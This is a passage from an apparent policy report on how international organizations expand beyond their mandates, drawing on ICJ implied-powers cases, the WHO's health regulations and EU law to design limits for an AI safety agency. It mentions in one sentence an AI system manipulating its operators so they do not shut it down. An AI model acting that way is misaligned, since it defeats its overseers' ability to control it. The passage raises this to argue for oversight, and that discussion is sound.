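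They found two such combinations. In one, the organization largely controlled its own hiring and promotion, and outsiders such as companies and campaign groups had wide access to it. In the other, it controlled hiring, spread authority widely among its departments and had a vague mandate. According to their scores, slack appeared in 10 of the 11 cases in which staffing rules favored the organization and in only one of the six in which the rules favored member states.

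The wording of the mandate made much less difference by itself. Six of the nine cases with fairly precise mandates showed slack, as did five of the eight with vague ones. The World Tourism Organization's mandate was equally vague before and after its reorganization, but its staffing rules shifted in favor of member states and its slack score fell from the maximum of 1 to 0.3. The International Civil Aviation Organization had a somewhat vague mandate but showed no sign of slack, probably because states were closely involved in its management and appointments.

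These results should worry anyone who expects a well-drafted charter alone to control an agency. But the sample is small, and some of the coding is debatable. Heldt and colleagues gave the World Health Organization (WHO) the most precise rating on their scale, even though its constitution sets the very broad aim of the highest possible level of health for all peoples. They also measured all kinds of slack, including idleness and poor management. Because they inferred slack from how states reacted, they would have missed any expansion that states tolerated, and might have counted budget cuts with other causes as evidence of slack.

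In an earlier comparison of the WHO and the WTO, Cortell and Peterson also found that staffing mattered. Professional staff were more likely than people on loan from governments to develop preferences of their own. The two organizations also illustrate different kinds of slack. American critics accused the WHO of doing too little in the coronavirus pandemic and the WTO's Appellate Body of doing too much. Heldt and colleagues acknowledge another interpretation of the WTO case, that the Trump administration had different goals from its predecessors and deliberately brought the Appellate Body to a halt.

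### Organizations that did not grow

The best-known examples of mission creep, such as the IMF, are well known because they grew, so studying only these would make growth look close to inevitable. Liu's study and the UN comparison by Heldt and colleagues both avoid the worst of this bias by including organizations that did not expand or showed no slack. Six of the 17 cases in the UN comparison had little or no slack, and Liu found that organizations whose main power was indifferent mostly kept to their existing subjects.

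But both samples include only organizations that were active enough to study. Organizations that have closed or have hardly any staff don't advertise jobs. Liu's data, for instance, leave out the Benelux Union, which has 49 employees. The political scientist Julia Gray calls organizations that carry on without achieving much "zombies," and many of these would be missing from the samples or barely visible in them. The available evidence therefore probably overstates how often organizations expand. If an AI agency's strongest members neglected it, stagnation might be a greater danger than expansion.

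An organization can also expand into a new subject without growing. Staff numbers in the UN system have grown by only about 3 percent a year, far less than the shifts Liu measured, so much of the new work must have displaced old work. One interviewee complained that climate economists were filling IMF posts that would once have gone to traditional macroeconomists. An AI agency that drifted into distributing computing power might test fewer dangerous models, which would be a loss even to people who liked the new program.

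Some apparent expansion also stays close to an agency's original technology. Liu estimates that only about 60 percent of the work the IAEA advertises concerns energy, and the rest includes health, the environment and agriculture. But the agricultural work includes using nuclear techniques to develop new seeds.

### What would raise or lower slack in an AI agency

An agency's officials would probably have more influence over its reach if few others had their expertise. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) describes how wealthy donors decided in 1993 to replace six organizations' separate AIDS programs with a single new body. Officials in all six vowed to thwart the plan, but the donors still let them design the new body because they had the necessary knowledge. The officials gave their own organizations permanent seats on its board and reserved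 five more for civil society groups. According to the study, states give experts influence over an institution as a reward for the large amount of work it takes to design it well.

Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that an AI agency would supervise. To recruit them, states might have to offer secure posts and considerable freedom, and the agency would also need regular access to the companies. Heldt and colleagues associate slack with a similar combination of independent staffing and wide outside access. Staff on loan from governments would be easier to control, but most of them would come from the few countries with strong AI institutes. Short contracts might help, as they seem to have done at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, where management controlled hiring but high turnover made slack less likely. However, an AI agency would then lose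 experience that it could hardly do without.

Secret information would make it harder for member states to monitor the agency. Inspectors might see trade secrets, or a model's instructions for making a pathogen, that they could not safely share with every member. If the agency told a delegate that a training run had to stop but that the reasons were too dangerous to disclose, the delegate would have to either trust the agency or reject its advice blindly. Still, the IAEA also handles confidential information, and Heldt and colleagues found little slack there. It had a precise mandate, a director-general who kept tight control, limited access for outsiders and staffing rules that favored member states.

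A crisis would create both the need and the excuse for new tasks. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank turned to health during the coronavirus pandemic and helped deliver vaccines. Columbia SIPA's *Migration and Asylum* describes how the field staff of international organizations shaped asylum policy in Greece in 2015 and 2016 without full official authority to do so. If members welcome such improvisation, it is better described as adaptation. But if withdrawing emergency powers requires unanimity, one member that has come to like them can keep them in place after the emergency ends.

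Rivalry between the United States and China could either restrain an AI agency's expansion or protect it. Each country would watch the agency for signs that it favored the other, which should reduce slack. Liu also found that expansion into AI was stronger where one country dominated an organization's leading members, so two evenly matched rivals might limit expansion. But the rivals would find it hard to agree on a correction, and if each had a veto over reversal, either could preserve an expansion that suited it.

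The United States or China could still refuse to pay, or leave. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, admitted Palestine as a member in 2011, the United States stopped paying its contributions, and in 2019 it withdrew. UNESCO could carry on without the United States, though with a much smaller budget. A frontier AI agency that lost the United States or China would also lose access to many of the models it was created to control.

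## How far does international law let an organization go beyond its charter?

Before withholding money or leaving, a state that thinks an agency has exceeded its mandate will probably argue that the agency has broken the law. International law lets an organization use powers its charter does not mention if its tasks require them, but it does not let the organization take up a subject its members never gave it. An AI agency would therefore have considerable freedom to choose its methods and less to choose its subjects. But the agency would usually be the first to judge whether it had stayed within its limits, and a court might never review that judgment.

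### Powers a charter does not mention

The leading statements of the law come from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. It decides disputes between states and answers legal questions from UN bodies in advisory opinions.

In 1948 several people working for the UN were harmed. Gunmen in Jerusalem killed one of them, Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for such harm, both for its own losses and for the victim's. The UN Charter mentioned neither kind of claim.

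The International Court of Justice answered this question in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). The judges first asked whether the UN could hold rights of its own. They thought it must be able to, because its members had given it special tasks and promised to assist it, and because it could hardly work if every claim needed joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries. They therefore agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses.

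Whether the UN could claim for the victim's losses was a harder question. The court said that an organization also has the powers its charter gives it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". Lawyers call these implied powers. The court argued that the power to claim for victims was essential because the UN sends people on dangerous missions, and they need protection to do the work properly. Their own governments may be unwilling to protect them, and people who rely on a government for protection may find it hard to stay independent of it. Eleven judges accepted this argument and four did not.

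One of the four, the American judge Green Hackworth, accepted in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth* (1949) that the UN could claim for its own losses. States had already agreed that the UN could make contracts, own property and go to court, and it could not protect those rights without being able to pursue a claim. But he presumed that members had written down the powers they wanted the UN to have. An implied power had to serve one of these express powers and be necessary for using it. He saw no such need for the UN to claim on the victim's behalf, since injured staff were still citizens of their own countries, which could bring claims for them in the usual way. If states wanted the UN to do it instead, they could sign an agreement.

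The majority started from the UN's duties, while Hackworth started from its list of powers. The majority could cite a 1926 precedent about a ban on night work in bakeries. The Court's predecessor had held that the International Labour Organization, which existed to protect employees, could propose rules that also covered the owner's own baking. An agency with a duty as large as preventing catastrophes and a short list of powers would be allowed to do far more under the majority's approach than under Hackworth's.

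### A looser test

The Court soon made the test easier to pass. In 1949 the General Assembly had set up an Administrative Tribunal to hear disputes between the UN and its staff. When the Tribunal awarded compensation to dismissed employees, some governments wanted the Assembly to refuse to pay, arguing that the Assembly had no power to create a tribunal whose judgments bound it.

The UN Charter did not provide for a staff tribunal, but in *Awards of Admin. Tribunal* (1954) the International Court of Justice held that the power to create one was essential. The judges reasoned that employment disputes were inevitable and that, because the UN was immune from suit in national courts, its staff would have no legal remedy without a tribunal. They added that this would be hard to reconcile with the UN's aim of promoting justice. The objecting governments replied that a tribunal whose judgments were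 not final would have met the need. The judges agreed that the Assembly could have chosen one, but held that the nature and scope of the measure were "a matter for determination by the General Assembly alone".

Under the Court's approach in this ruling, a "necessary" power has to be essential, but each use of it does not. An agency that needs some way to inspect data centers could therefore choose an intrusive method, even if a less intrusive one would have worked.

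Hackworth (1954) dissented again, arguing in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth* that implied powers exist to carry out express powers, not to replace or change them. He reasoned that no implied power was needed because the Charter expressly let the Assembly create subsidiary bodies, and that a subsidiary body could not control the organ that had created it.

A larger dispute followed over the cost of peacekeeping. The UN had sent forces to the Middle East in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960, and the Assembly set aside $100 million for ten months of the Congo operation in 1961. Some members refused to pay their share. They argued that the Charter left action on peace and security to the Security Council, so the Assembly could not bill them for it.

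In the International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of U.N* (1962), the judges answered that the Security Council's responsibility for peace and security was "primary" but not exclusive. Only the Council could order coercive action, but the General Assembly could organize peacekeeping if the states concerned agreed to it. The judges also set out a general presumption that an action is within the UN's powers if the UN can reasonably say it was "appropriate for the fulfilment of one of the stated purposes". Even if the wrong organ had acted, that might be only an internal irregularity, and the UN might still owe the money.

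"Appropriate" is a lower standard than "essential", and the presumption puts the burden of proof on the objecting state. The judges added that the UN's purposes and powers, though broad, were not unlimited. But those purposes include peace, human rights and economic cooperation, and most things a large organization might do will serve one of them. The same presumption would be less help to an AI agency with a single purpose, unless that purpose were defined by a term as elastic as "catastrophic risks".

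### The question the WHO could not ask

In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution, given the effects on health and the environment. The UN Charter allows specialized agencies such as the WHO to ask the Court only about legal questions "arising within the scope of their activities". In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court found by eleven votes to three that the question fell outside that scope and refused to answer it.

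The International Court of Justice accepted that the WHO could study how nuclear weapons affect health and take measures to protect people if they were used. But the WHO had asked whether using the weapons was legal, and its work did not depend on the answer, because doctors would have to treat the same burns and radiation sickness either way.

The WHO's constitution also gave it the function "generally to take all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization". The judges found no sufficient connection between this function and the question, even though a nuclear war would plainly defeat any health objective. The World Health Assembly had said that no health service could do much for the victims of even one nuclear weapon, so prevention was the only appropriate response, and prevention required clarity about the law. The judges rejected this argument because the WHO could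 carry out only the kinds of prevention that its constitution assigned to it.

The judges based these answers on the principle of speciality. Unlike a state, which can act on any subject, an international organization has only the powers that its members give it, and the limits of those powers depend on "the common interests whose promotion those States entrust to them". The judges repeated that organizations also have implied powers, but said that a power to address the legality of nuclear weapons was not a necessary implication of a charter about health.

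The judges also relied on how the UN system divides its work. The UN has general powers, while its specialized agencies have powers in particular sectors. Questions about the use of force and disarmament belong to the UN. The judges thought the idea of a specialized agency would mean almost nothing if an agency could take up the legality of a weapon merely because the weapon might affect its objectives.

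The General Assembly had asked the Court a similar question, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answered it the same day, in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The UN Charter lets the Assembly ask about "any legal question", without the restriction that applies to agencies, and disarmament is part of the Assembly's normal work. The judges voted thirteen to one to answer, according to the text reprinted in *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2015). Ten of the eleven judges who had refused the WHO's request voted to answer the Assembly's, so their objection had been to who was asking, not to the subject.

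### What a purpose needs and what it excludes

The judges set out speciality and implied powers in a single paragraph of the WHO opinion, as if the two were easy to reconcile, and in simple cases they are. For example, a health agency may sign a lease for its offices even though its charter doesn't mention leases, but it may not run an army.

The doctrines of implied powers and speciality can give different answers when something outside an organization's field has a large effect inside it. Implied powers allows an organization to do what its purpose requires. Preventing a nuclear war would do more for health than most medical programs, so this doctrine tends to support WHO action on nuclear weapons. Speciality limits an organization to the field its founders gave it, and the founders of a health organization left the laws of war to others. The result depends on how broadly one describes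 the organization's purpose, which neither doctrine settles. The European Union's rule of conferral, which lets it act only where its treaties give it competence, raises the same difficulty.

The WHO opinion is the best authority for confining an AI agency, but it doesn't apply perfectly. It dealt with an agency's right to put a question to the Court, which the UN Charter expressly restricts. The judges also relied heavily on the fact that another body was responsible for weapons. States would presumably create an AI agency because no other body was doing its job, and if they placed it outside the UN system, the argument about the UN's division of work would be weaker still.

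In the same opinion, the judges quoted a ruling by the Court's predecessor on the European Commission of the Danube, which managed navigation on the river. The earlier court had held that such a body may exercise its functions "to their full extent" unless its statute restricts it. Drafters who want a limit therefore have good reason to state it explicitly.

### How practice changes a charter

The words of a charter can also acquire a new meaning over time. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an interpreter reads a treaty's terms in their context and in light of its object and purpose, and takes account of later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". For example, the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members for most important Security Council decisions. Members have long accepted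 that an abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision, although nobody has amended the text to say so.

Budgets are a good place to look for such practice. In the peacekeeping case, the objectors argued that "budget" covered only administrative costs. The International Court of Justice noted that the Assembly had passed resolutions every year since 1947 setting aside money for unforeseen expenses of maintaining peace and security. Through 1959, no state voted against these resolutions except in three years when the text also covered decorations for the Korean War. The judges took this record as support for reading "budget" broadly.

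The WHO had no comparable record. The International Court of Justice found that the resolutions the WHO relied on dealt with the health effects of nuclear weapons, not their legality. The 1993 resolution did raise legality, but some members opposed it as soon as the subject came up, so it could not show that the members agreed. The Court also said that a majority can follow all the voting rules and still adopt a resolution that is ultra vires, meaning beyond the organization's powers.

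These cases do not fully settle whose agreement counts. The Vienna Convention refers to the parties, which suggests all of them, while the 1962 judges relied on votes in the Assembly. In an organization that decides by majority, a long series of votes may show only what the majority wanted. Still, a government that dislikes a new activity has good reason to object on the record the first time it appears. A small budget item approved without comment ten years in a row may do more to change a charter than one controversial resolution.

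Sinclair's history of organizations that grew without formally amending their charters includes UN peacekeeping and the World Bank. The UN Charter does not contain the word "peacekeeping". The World Bank's founders told it to consider only economics in its decisions, but it later took up how its borrowers govern themselves. These cases support the fear that a fixed text will not keep a mandate from expanding. But states may still consent to an expansion without amending the charter. The UN General Assembly set up the Middle East peacekeeping force without a dissenting vote, and the force entered Egypt with the Egyptian government's consent.

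### Who decides

Many countries have courts that can strike down a government's acts, and sometimes its laws. The UN has no such procedure. In 1945 some delegations proposed giving the International Court of Justice the final say on the meaning of the UN Charter, but the proposals failed. The Court concluded in 1962 that each UN organ must therefore, "in the first place at least", determine its own jurisdiction.

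A state that loses a vote cannot request an advisory opinion by itself. Only an authorized body can, and the majority that approved a new activity may not want it to. That majority can also try to control the question. In 1961 France proposed asking the Court whether the Assembly had followed the Charter in deciding on the peacekeeping expenditures. The Assembly rejected the amendment and asked only whether the expenditures were "expenses of the Organization". The judges said that they could consider the Charter anyway, but another court might be less independent.

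Even a favorable opinion from the Court may not settle the question. In a debate on the 1949 opinion, a delegate told the Assembly's legal committee that requesting the Court's views did not by itself bind UN members to them, according to a United Nations record.

The WHO lost in 1996 because it had to ask the Court for an advisory opinion. If it had instead published a report declaring nuclear weapons unlawful, the judges would have had no request to refuse. The WHO's reading of its own constitution would have stood at least until someone else brought the report before the Court.

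A charter can provide for more review than this. The WHO's constitution has a procedure for disputes between states over its interpretation, and an AI treaty could let any member take the agency to court. Delay would be a problem, though. The Court received the WHO's request in September 1993 and answered in July 1996. If an AI agency's orders stayed in force during a case that long, the models concerned would be obsolete before the judges ruled. If a challenge suspended the orders, a company's government could defeat them by suing.

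### Three orders under the specimen clause

The phrase "measures necessary" in the specimen clause resembles the WHO's "all necessary action", which did not bring a new subject within the WHO's mandate. The phrase would probably help the agency expand its methods much more than its subjects. It would also weaken Hackworth's safeguard of tying implied powers to express ones, because the express power here is almost as wide as the agency's purpose.

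Suppose the agency orders a halt to a training run that would produce a system posing a catastrophic risk. The order would be valid under both doctrines, because the agency cannot prevent development without some means of stopping it, and the members created the agency for that purpose. Any dispute would be over whether the run poses such a risk, which the agency would be the first to judge. A government might also argue that the agency can give orders only to states, not directly to a company. The clause leaves this open, but a direct order is hardly essential if the government is willing to enforce the halt itself.

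Next, the agency requires companies to install filters that stop their models from helping users design pathogens. The 1954 opinion supports the agency's position. If the agency has the power to prevent dangerous use, it is largely free to choose between banning a model and filtering its answers, and filtering is the milder measure. Hackworth would have asked whether national regulators could do this instead, as he asked whether governments could bring claims for their own injured citizens.

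The principle of speciality should also allow the filter order, because the order regulates what an AI system does. But it should allow the order only for models that could give serious help with a pathogen, since the clause covers only systems that pose catastrophic risks. An order to biology journals or to companies that make DNA would be much harder to defend. The agency could show that their work affects its objective, but the WHO could show that nuclear weapons affect health, and the International Court of Justice still held that the legality of using them was outside the WHO's competence.

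The last order bans AI systems from producing political persuasion. The agency might argue that persuasive AI could bring extremists to power or push a country into war. Under the 1962 presumption, that argument might put the burden on the objectors, because it plausibly links the order to a stated purpose. Under the 1949 test, the order should fail, because the agency can inspect models and stop dangerous ones without controlling their output about elections.

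Speciality is the strongest objection to this order. Political speech can affect almost anything, including the risk of catastrophe, and an agency that could regulate whatever affects its objective would have the general competence of a state. The objection is slightly weaker here than it was against the WHO, because no other international body is specifically responsible for political speech, as the UN is for disarmament. The agency would also have a good case for a much narrower order against a system that manipulates its operators into not shutting it down, because that kind of persuasion is also a way for them to lose control of the system.

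The agency might avoid a legal fight by publishing voluntary guidelines on political persuasion instead of issuing an order. It could fund them from its annual budget and see whether any member objects.

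## What happened when the world's health regulations stopped listing diseases?

In 2005 the WHO's members replaced a closed list of three diseases with a definition that covers almost any serious threat to human health. The WHO has since declared nine international emergencies, all over infectious diseases. Members agreed to the change openly and gave the WHO little power to issue orders, so the episode is better evidence of how lists fail than of how officials exceed their mandates.

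### Three diseases

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how countries report and contain diseases that cross borders. The World Health Assembly adopted them under that name in 1969. Their list of diseases began with six, but by 1981, after the eradication of smallpox, only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained. A government had to report cases to the WHO, and the rules limited what other countries could do to its travelers and goods in response.

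Anyone could check whether a disease was on the list, but the list left out many later health threats. Neither HIV, which spread around the world, nor Ebola was ever on it. Governments also failed to report listed diseases, because they expected other countries to ban their exports even when the rules didn't allow it. Peru lost food exports after it reported cholera in 1991, and India lost trade and tourists over an outbreak of plague in 1994. The World Health Assembly asked for a revision in 1995, but the work went slowly.

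Then a new pneumonia, later named SARS, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China did not report it to the WHO until February 2003, and the Regulations did not oblige it to report a disease that wasn't on the list. SARS reached more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800 people. Without waiting for new powers, the WHO used unofficial reports and advised travelers to postpone trips to places such as Hong Kong and Toronto, although the 1969 rules had no procedure for such advice. Canada objected to the advice about Toronto, but the Assembly endorsed the use of unofficial reports in May 2003, and members wrote both practices into the revised Regulations in 2005. Some of the 2005 expansion therefore started as drift and was approved afterwards, much as UNDP's work on climate change was.

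### "Irrespective of origin or source"

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), which took effect in June 2007, define a disease as "an illness or medical condition, irrespective of origin or source", that causes or could cause "significant harm to humans". A chemical leak or a radioactive shipment can therefore fall under the same rules as a virus. The definition of an event is even wider and includes "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", so a damaged reactor could count as an event before anyone fell ill.

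Lawyers and emergency planners call this all-hazards scope, meaning that the rules cover any event that meets a test of severity, rather than a fixed list of hazards. The drafters set some limits. Public health responses must be "restricted to public health risks" and must avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade. The term "health measure" excludes law enforcement and security measures. If a government reports an event that involves the IAEA's competence, the WHO must notify the IAEA immediately, which makes it harder for the WHO to treat a nuclear accident as its responsibility alone.

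### The four questions in Annex 2

A government decides what to report by working through a flowchart in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which still relies partly on lists. WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* names four diseases that governments must always report: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. Officials must always assess diseases on a second list, which includes cholera and the viral fevers related to Ebola. They must also assess any other event of potential international concern, even if nobody knows its cause.

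Officials assess an event by asking four questions. The first is whether its impact on public health is serious, for example because many people are dying or hospitals can't cope. The second is whether the event is unusual or unexpected, such as a familiar disease appearing in the wrong season. The other two are whether there is a significant risk of international spread and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade. According to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, if the answer to any two is yes, the government has 24 hours to notify the WHO.

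Suppose several children suffer kidney failure after taking an imported cough syrup. The government must report the cases because they are serious and unexpected, even if no one yet knows what is in the syrup. The 1969 rules would not have required a report, because they covered only listed diseases.

The question about restrictions is odd because the answer depends on how other governments might behave. An unexpected illness near a meat-packing plant could qualify even if it was mild and unlikely to spread, as long as alarmed importing countries might restrict trade. Such a broad test is tolerable because an event that meets it only has to be reported.

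A WHO negotiating draft had already combined a duty to assess events, whatever their cause, with a list of notifiable diseases. Members kept both in the final version, apparently because they did not trust a general test to catch the diseases they feared most.

### How the WHO declares an emergency

Most reported events never become a public health emergency of international concern. The WHO's Director-General can declare one only for an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response.

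WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the current procedure. If the Director-General believes an emergency is under way, he or she consults the affected government. If the two agree, the Director-General asks a committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The Director-General makes the final decision, so the affected government has no veto. In May 2026 the Director-General declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda after consulting both governments, and was to convene the committee afterwards, according to TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026).

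This leaves the WHO considerable discretion, which it has used both to hold back from declaring emergencies and to declare them. During an earlier Ebola epidemic in the Congo, the committee advised in April 2019 that a declaration would bring "no added benefit", a test that doesn't appear in the Regulations. The epidemic had killed more than 1,400 people by June, and the WHO declared an emergency in July. With mpox in 2022, the Director-General declared an emergency even though his committee had not reached a consensus.

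### An open subject and weak powers

A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, such as advice to screen travelers or trace patients' contacts. The 2005 text defines these as "non-binding advice", and members have kept that wording. They can be quite specific. Those in WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) addressed different groups of countries according to their risk from Ebola.

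Governments can ignore this advice. Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) reports that the WHO advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. The WHO gave similar advice at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but many governments closed their borders anyway. The WHO can ask a government to justify such restrictions but cannot punish it.

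Members gave the WHO more power to gather and share information. Governments must answer its questions about unofficial reports within 24 hours. If a government refuses the WHO's help, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries, so a government that hides an outbreak risks having its neighbors learn of it from the WHO.

Advice can also have practical effects even when it isn't legally binding. When the WHO extended its polio recommendations in August 2026, Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) called them "international travel restrictions". A country that needs foreign funding and open borders may feel it has little choice but to comply.

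### Nine emergencies since 2009

| Emergency | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 2009 | August 2010 |
| Polio | May 2014 | Still in force |
| Ebola in West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 |
| Zika and associated disorders | February 2016 | November 2016 |
| Ebola in eastern Congo | July 2019 | June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 |
| Mpox | July 2022 | May 2023 |
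| Mpox, new variant | August 2024 | September 2025 |
| Ebola, Bundibugyo virus | May 2026 | Still in force |

None of these emergencies was chemical, nuclear or social. The WHO did not even convene a committee over the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 or the use of chemical weapons in Syria. Even the declaration that made the most use of the new definition concerned an infectious disease, Zika. The WHO issued it in response to clusters of birth defects and a nerve disorder, before scientists had established that the virus caused the birth defects.

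One plausible reason is that other organizations were responsible for nuclear accidents and chemical weapons. Another is that an emergency, by definition, must involve the international spread of disease, which fits a virus better than an explosion. Declarations also reduce trade and tourism in the affected country, which gives a Director-General reason to make few of them. But nine cases are too few to show that the WHO will never use the wider definition, and the emergency record covers only one part of the WHO's work.

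The length of emergencies is better evidence of drift. Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and they may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly after the emergency was declared. For polio, that Assembly met in May 2015, but the recommendations were still being extended eleven years later. The WHO could argue that each finding that the emergency continues is a new declaration, but then the time limit would never force recommendations to end. Members have tolerated the extensions, perhaps because polio is still spreading in Pakistan and Afghanistan, as Daily Pakistan reports, so the extensions may be adaptation rather than drift. An AI charter that relied on expiry dates to control emergency powers would still need to specify who could renew those powers and how often.

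The latest Ebola emergency is a much more obvious use of the procedure. By 17 November 2026, the Congo had recorded 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The next day, the Director-General found that the emergency continued.

### The 2024 amendments

After COVID-19, members revised the Regulations again. The Assembly adopted the amendments on 1 June 2024, and the WHO formally notified governments on 19 September. An amendment binds every party that doesn't reject it in time. Most had until 19 July 2025, and the changes took effect for them on 19 September 2025. Four countries had longer because they had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened these deadlines. Not rejecting an amendment is formal consent, but it counts for less than ratification because a country's parliament may never vote on it.

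The amendments created a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, which applies only to communicable diseases. The disease must be spreading widely or at high risk of doing so. It must also threaten to overwhelm health systems, threaten substantial social or economic disruption, and require a rapid international response across whole governments and societies. Members therefore excluded chemical and nuclear hazards from the top level of alert, even though the general definition covers them. In May 2026 the WHO found that Ebola did not qualify as a pandemic emergency, according to TimesLIVE.

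The WHO's role grew more in the distribution of medical products. During an emergency, it must now "facilitate, and work to remove barriers to, timely and equitable access" to vaccines, medicines, tests and other supplies. The Director-General has to assess what countries need, use or help create systems for allocating supplies, and help countries expand production if they ask. Governments have to cooperate, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources". The WHO still can't use these duties to seize vaccines or order a company to share them, but rules that once dealt mainly with stopping disease at borders now also cover who benefits from medical technology. An AI safety agency could similarly take on the distribution of computing power.

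Members refused some larger changes. They rejected an "early action alert" for events below the level of an emergency. Some governments also proposed deleting the word "non-binding" from the definition of recommendations, but others refused. That refusal is strong evidence that the members did not want the WHO to have the power to issue binding recommendations.

### The American rejection

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a statement from the US health department, said they would let the WHO "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit". The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that he regretted the decision, that the amendments respected national sovereignty and that the WHO could not impose lockdowns.

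Tedros was right about the lockdowns. The WHO's recommendations are still advice, and the Regulations still recognize each state's right to make its own health laws. *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (Aboulenein, 2025) also correctly calls the rules "legally binding", because they do require governments to report outbreaks and prepare for them.

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio also objected, in a joint statement published by HHS, that the amendments were vague, had received too little public input, would draw the WHO into "political issues like solidarity" and would expand its role in providing equitable access to medical products. They had a point about the larger role, and the amendments did add equity and solidarity to the principles of the Regulations. They were wrong that countries would have to adopt digital health documents,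 because the amended rules also allow paper ones.

They also feared that the amendments would stifle scientific debate. Under the amended Regulations, countries should develop the capacity to address misinformation and disinformation. A government that wanted to censor its critics could cite this provision as its reason, although the provision gives the WHO no power to remove anything from the internet.

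Rejecting the amendments exempted the United States from the new duties but didn't stop other countries from accepting them. Italy also rejected the amendments, according to the Italian news agency 9colonne. In January 2026 the United States left the WHO altogether. In *Termination of U.S. Membership in the World Health Organization (WHO)*, Rubio and Kennedy (2026) said that the WHO had "abandoned its core mission", a complaint very like the one American officials made about the UN's AI bodies. Members had even stated expressly in the separate Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 that the WHO had no authority over lockdowns. An agency can evidently lose a powerful member over powers it doesn't have, so an AI agency would need limits that outsiders could easily understand and lawyers found convincing.

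### What an AI agency could copy

An AI treaty with a closed list could fail in the way the 1969 Regulations did. If its charter covered only biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control, and a model then caused a financial crash, the agency would have to ignore the crash, stretch one of the listed dangers to cover it, or wait for an amendment. The health revision took ten years from the Assembly's request to adoption, and two more to enter into force.

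Drafters might therefore copy the questions in Annex 2. They could require governments to report an AI incident within 24 hours if it met two of four tests: it did serious harm, it was unexpected, it risked spreading across borders, and it risked leading other countries to restrict the technology. The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face would probably qualify because it was unexpected and AI agents can easily cross borders. But a foreign campaign of AI-written election propaganda might also qualify, because it could do serious harm and would cross a border.

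The word "disease" excludes propaganda from the WHO's regulations, because a political message isn't a medical condition, however harmful it is. The WHO's four questions alone wouldn't exclude it. AI has no equivalent word, since "AI incident" could cover anything from a stolen model to an offensive joke. An AI agency that copied the four questions without a similar limit would therefore have a much broader subject than the WHO.

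It would also be dangerous to give an AI agency a remit as open-ended as the WHO's but stronger powers. The specimen clause would let an agency take "the measures necessary" to prevent a catastrophe, and many supporters of an AI agency want it to be able to stop a training run. The WHO has never had a comparable power, so its restraint in declaring emergencies is poor evidence of how such an agency would behave. But an AI agency that could only give advice might be unable to stop the kind of training run it was created to prevent.

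A compromise would keep the reporting duty broad but list the dangers that justify a binding order. Officials could then learn about a new kind of harm without automatically gaining power over it. The list would still go out of date, and members would need a faster way to amend it than the process used to revise the health regulations, which lasted from 1995 to 2007.

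## How has the European Union gained ground under a rule of conferred powers?

The European Union's treaties list the subjects on which it may act, and its Court of Justice can issue rulings that bind it. Even so, the EU has moved into subjects that its members thought they had kept for themselves. EU lawmakers did much of this through one broad power to keep the EU's internal market working. The Court has struck down a few of their measures, but more often its rulings have given them guidance on how to word later ones.

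Under the principle of conferral, set out in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the members keep any competence, or legal power to act on a subject, that they have not given the EU in the treaties. Conferral is the EU's version of the principle of speciality. The EU also has implied powers, which EUR-Lex's *Implied powers* traces to the EU's express powers or objectives, but two express clauses have strained the rule more.

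### Two broad clauses

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonize national laws (replace different national rules with a common one) if this helps the internal market work. For example, if every country required a different health warning on cigarettes, a manufacturer would need a different packet for each country, so the EU may set one warning for all of them.

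Article 114 excludes taxes, the free movement of people and the rights of employees, but no other subject. Other parts of the treaty set tighter limits. The article on public health, for example, forbids the EU to harmonize health laws. But Weatherill's *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* (2011) explains that lawmakers can still do so under Article 114 if differences between national health laws obstruct trade. Health can then be the decisive factor in the rule they choose, which can even ban a product.

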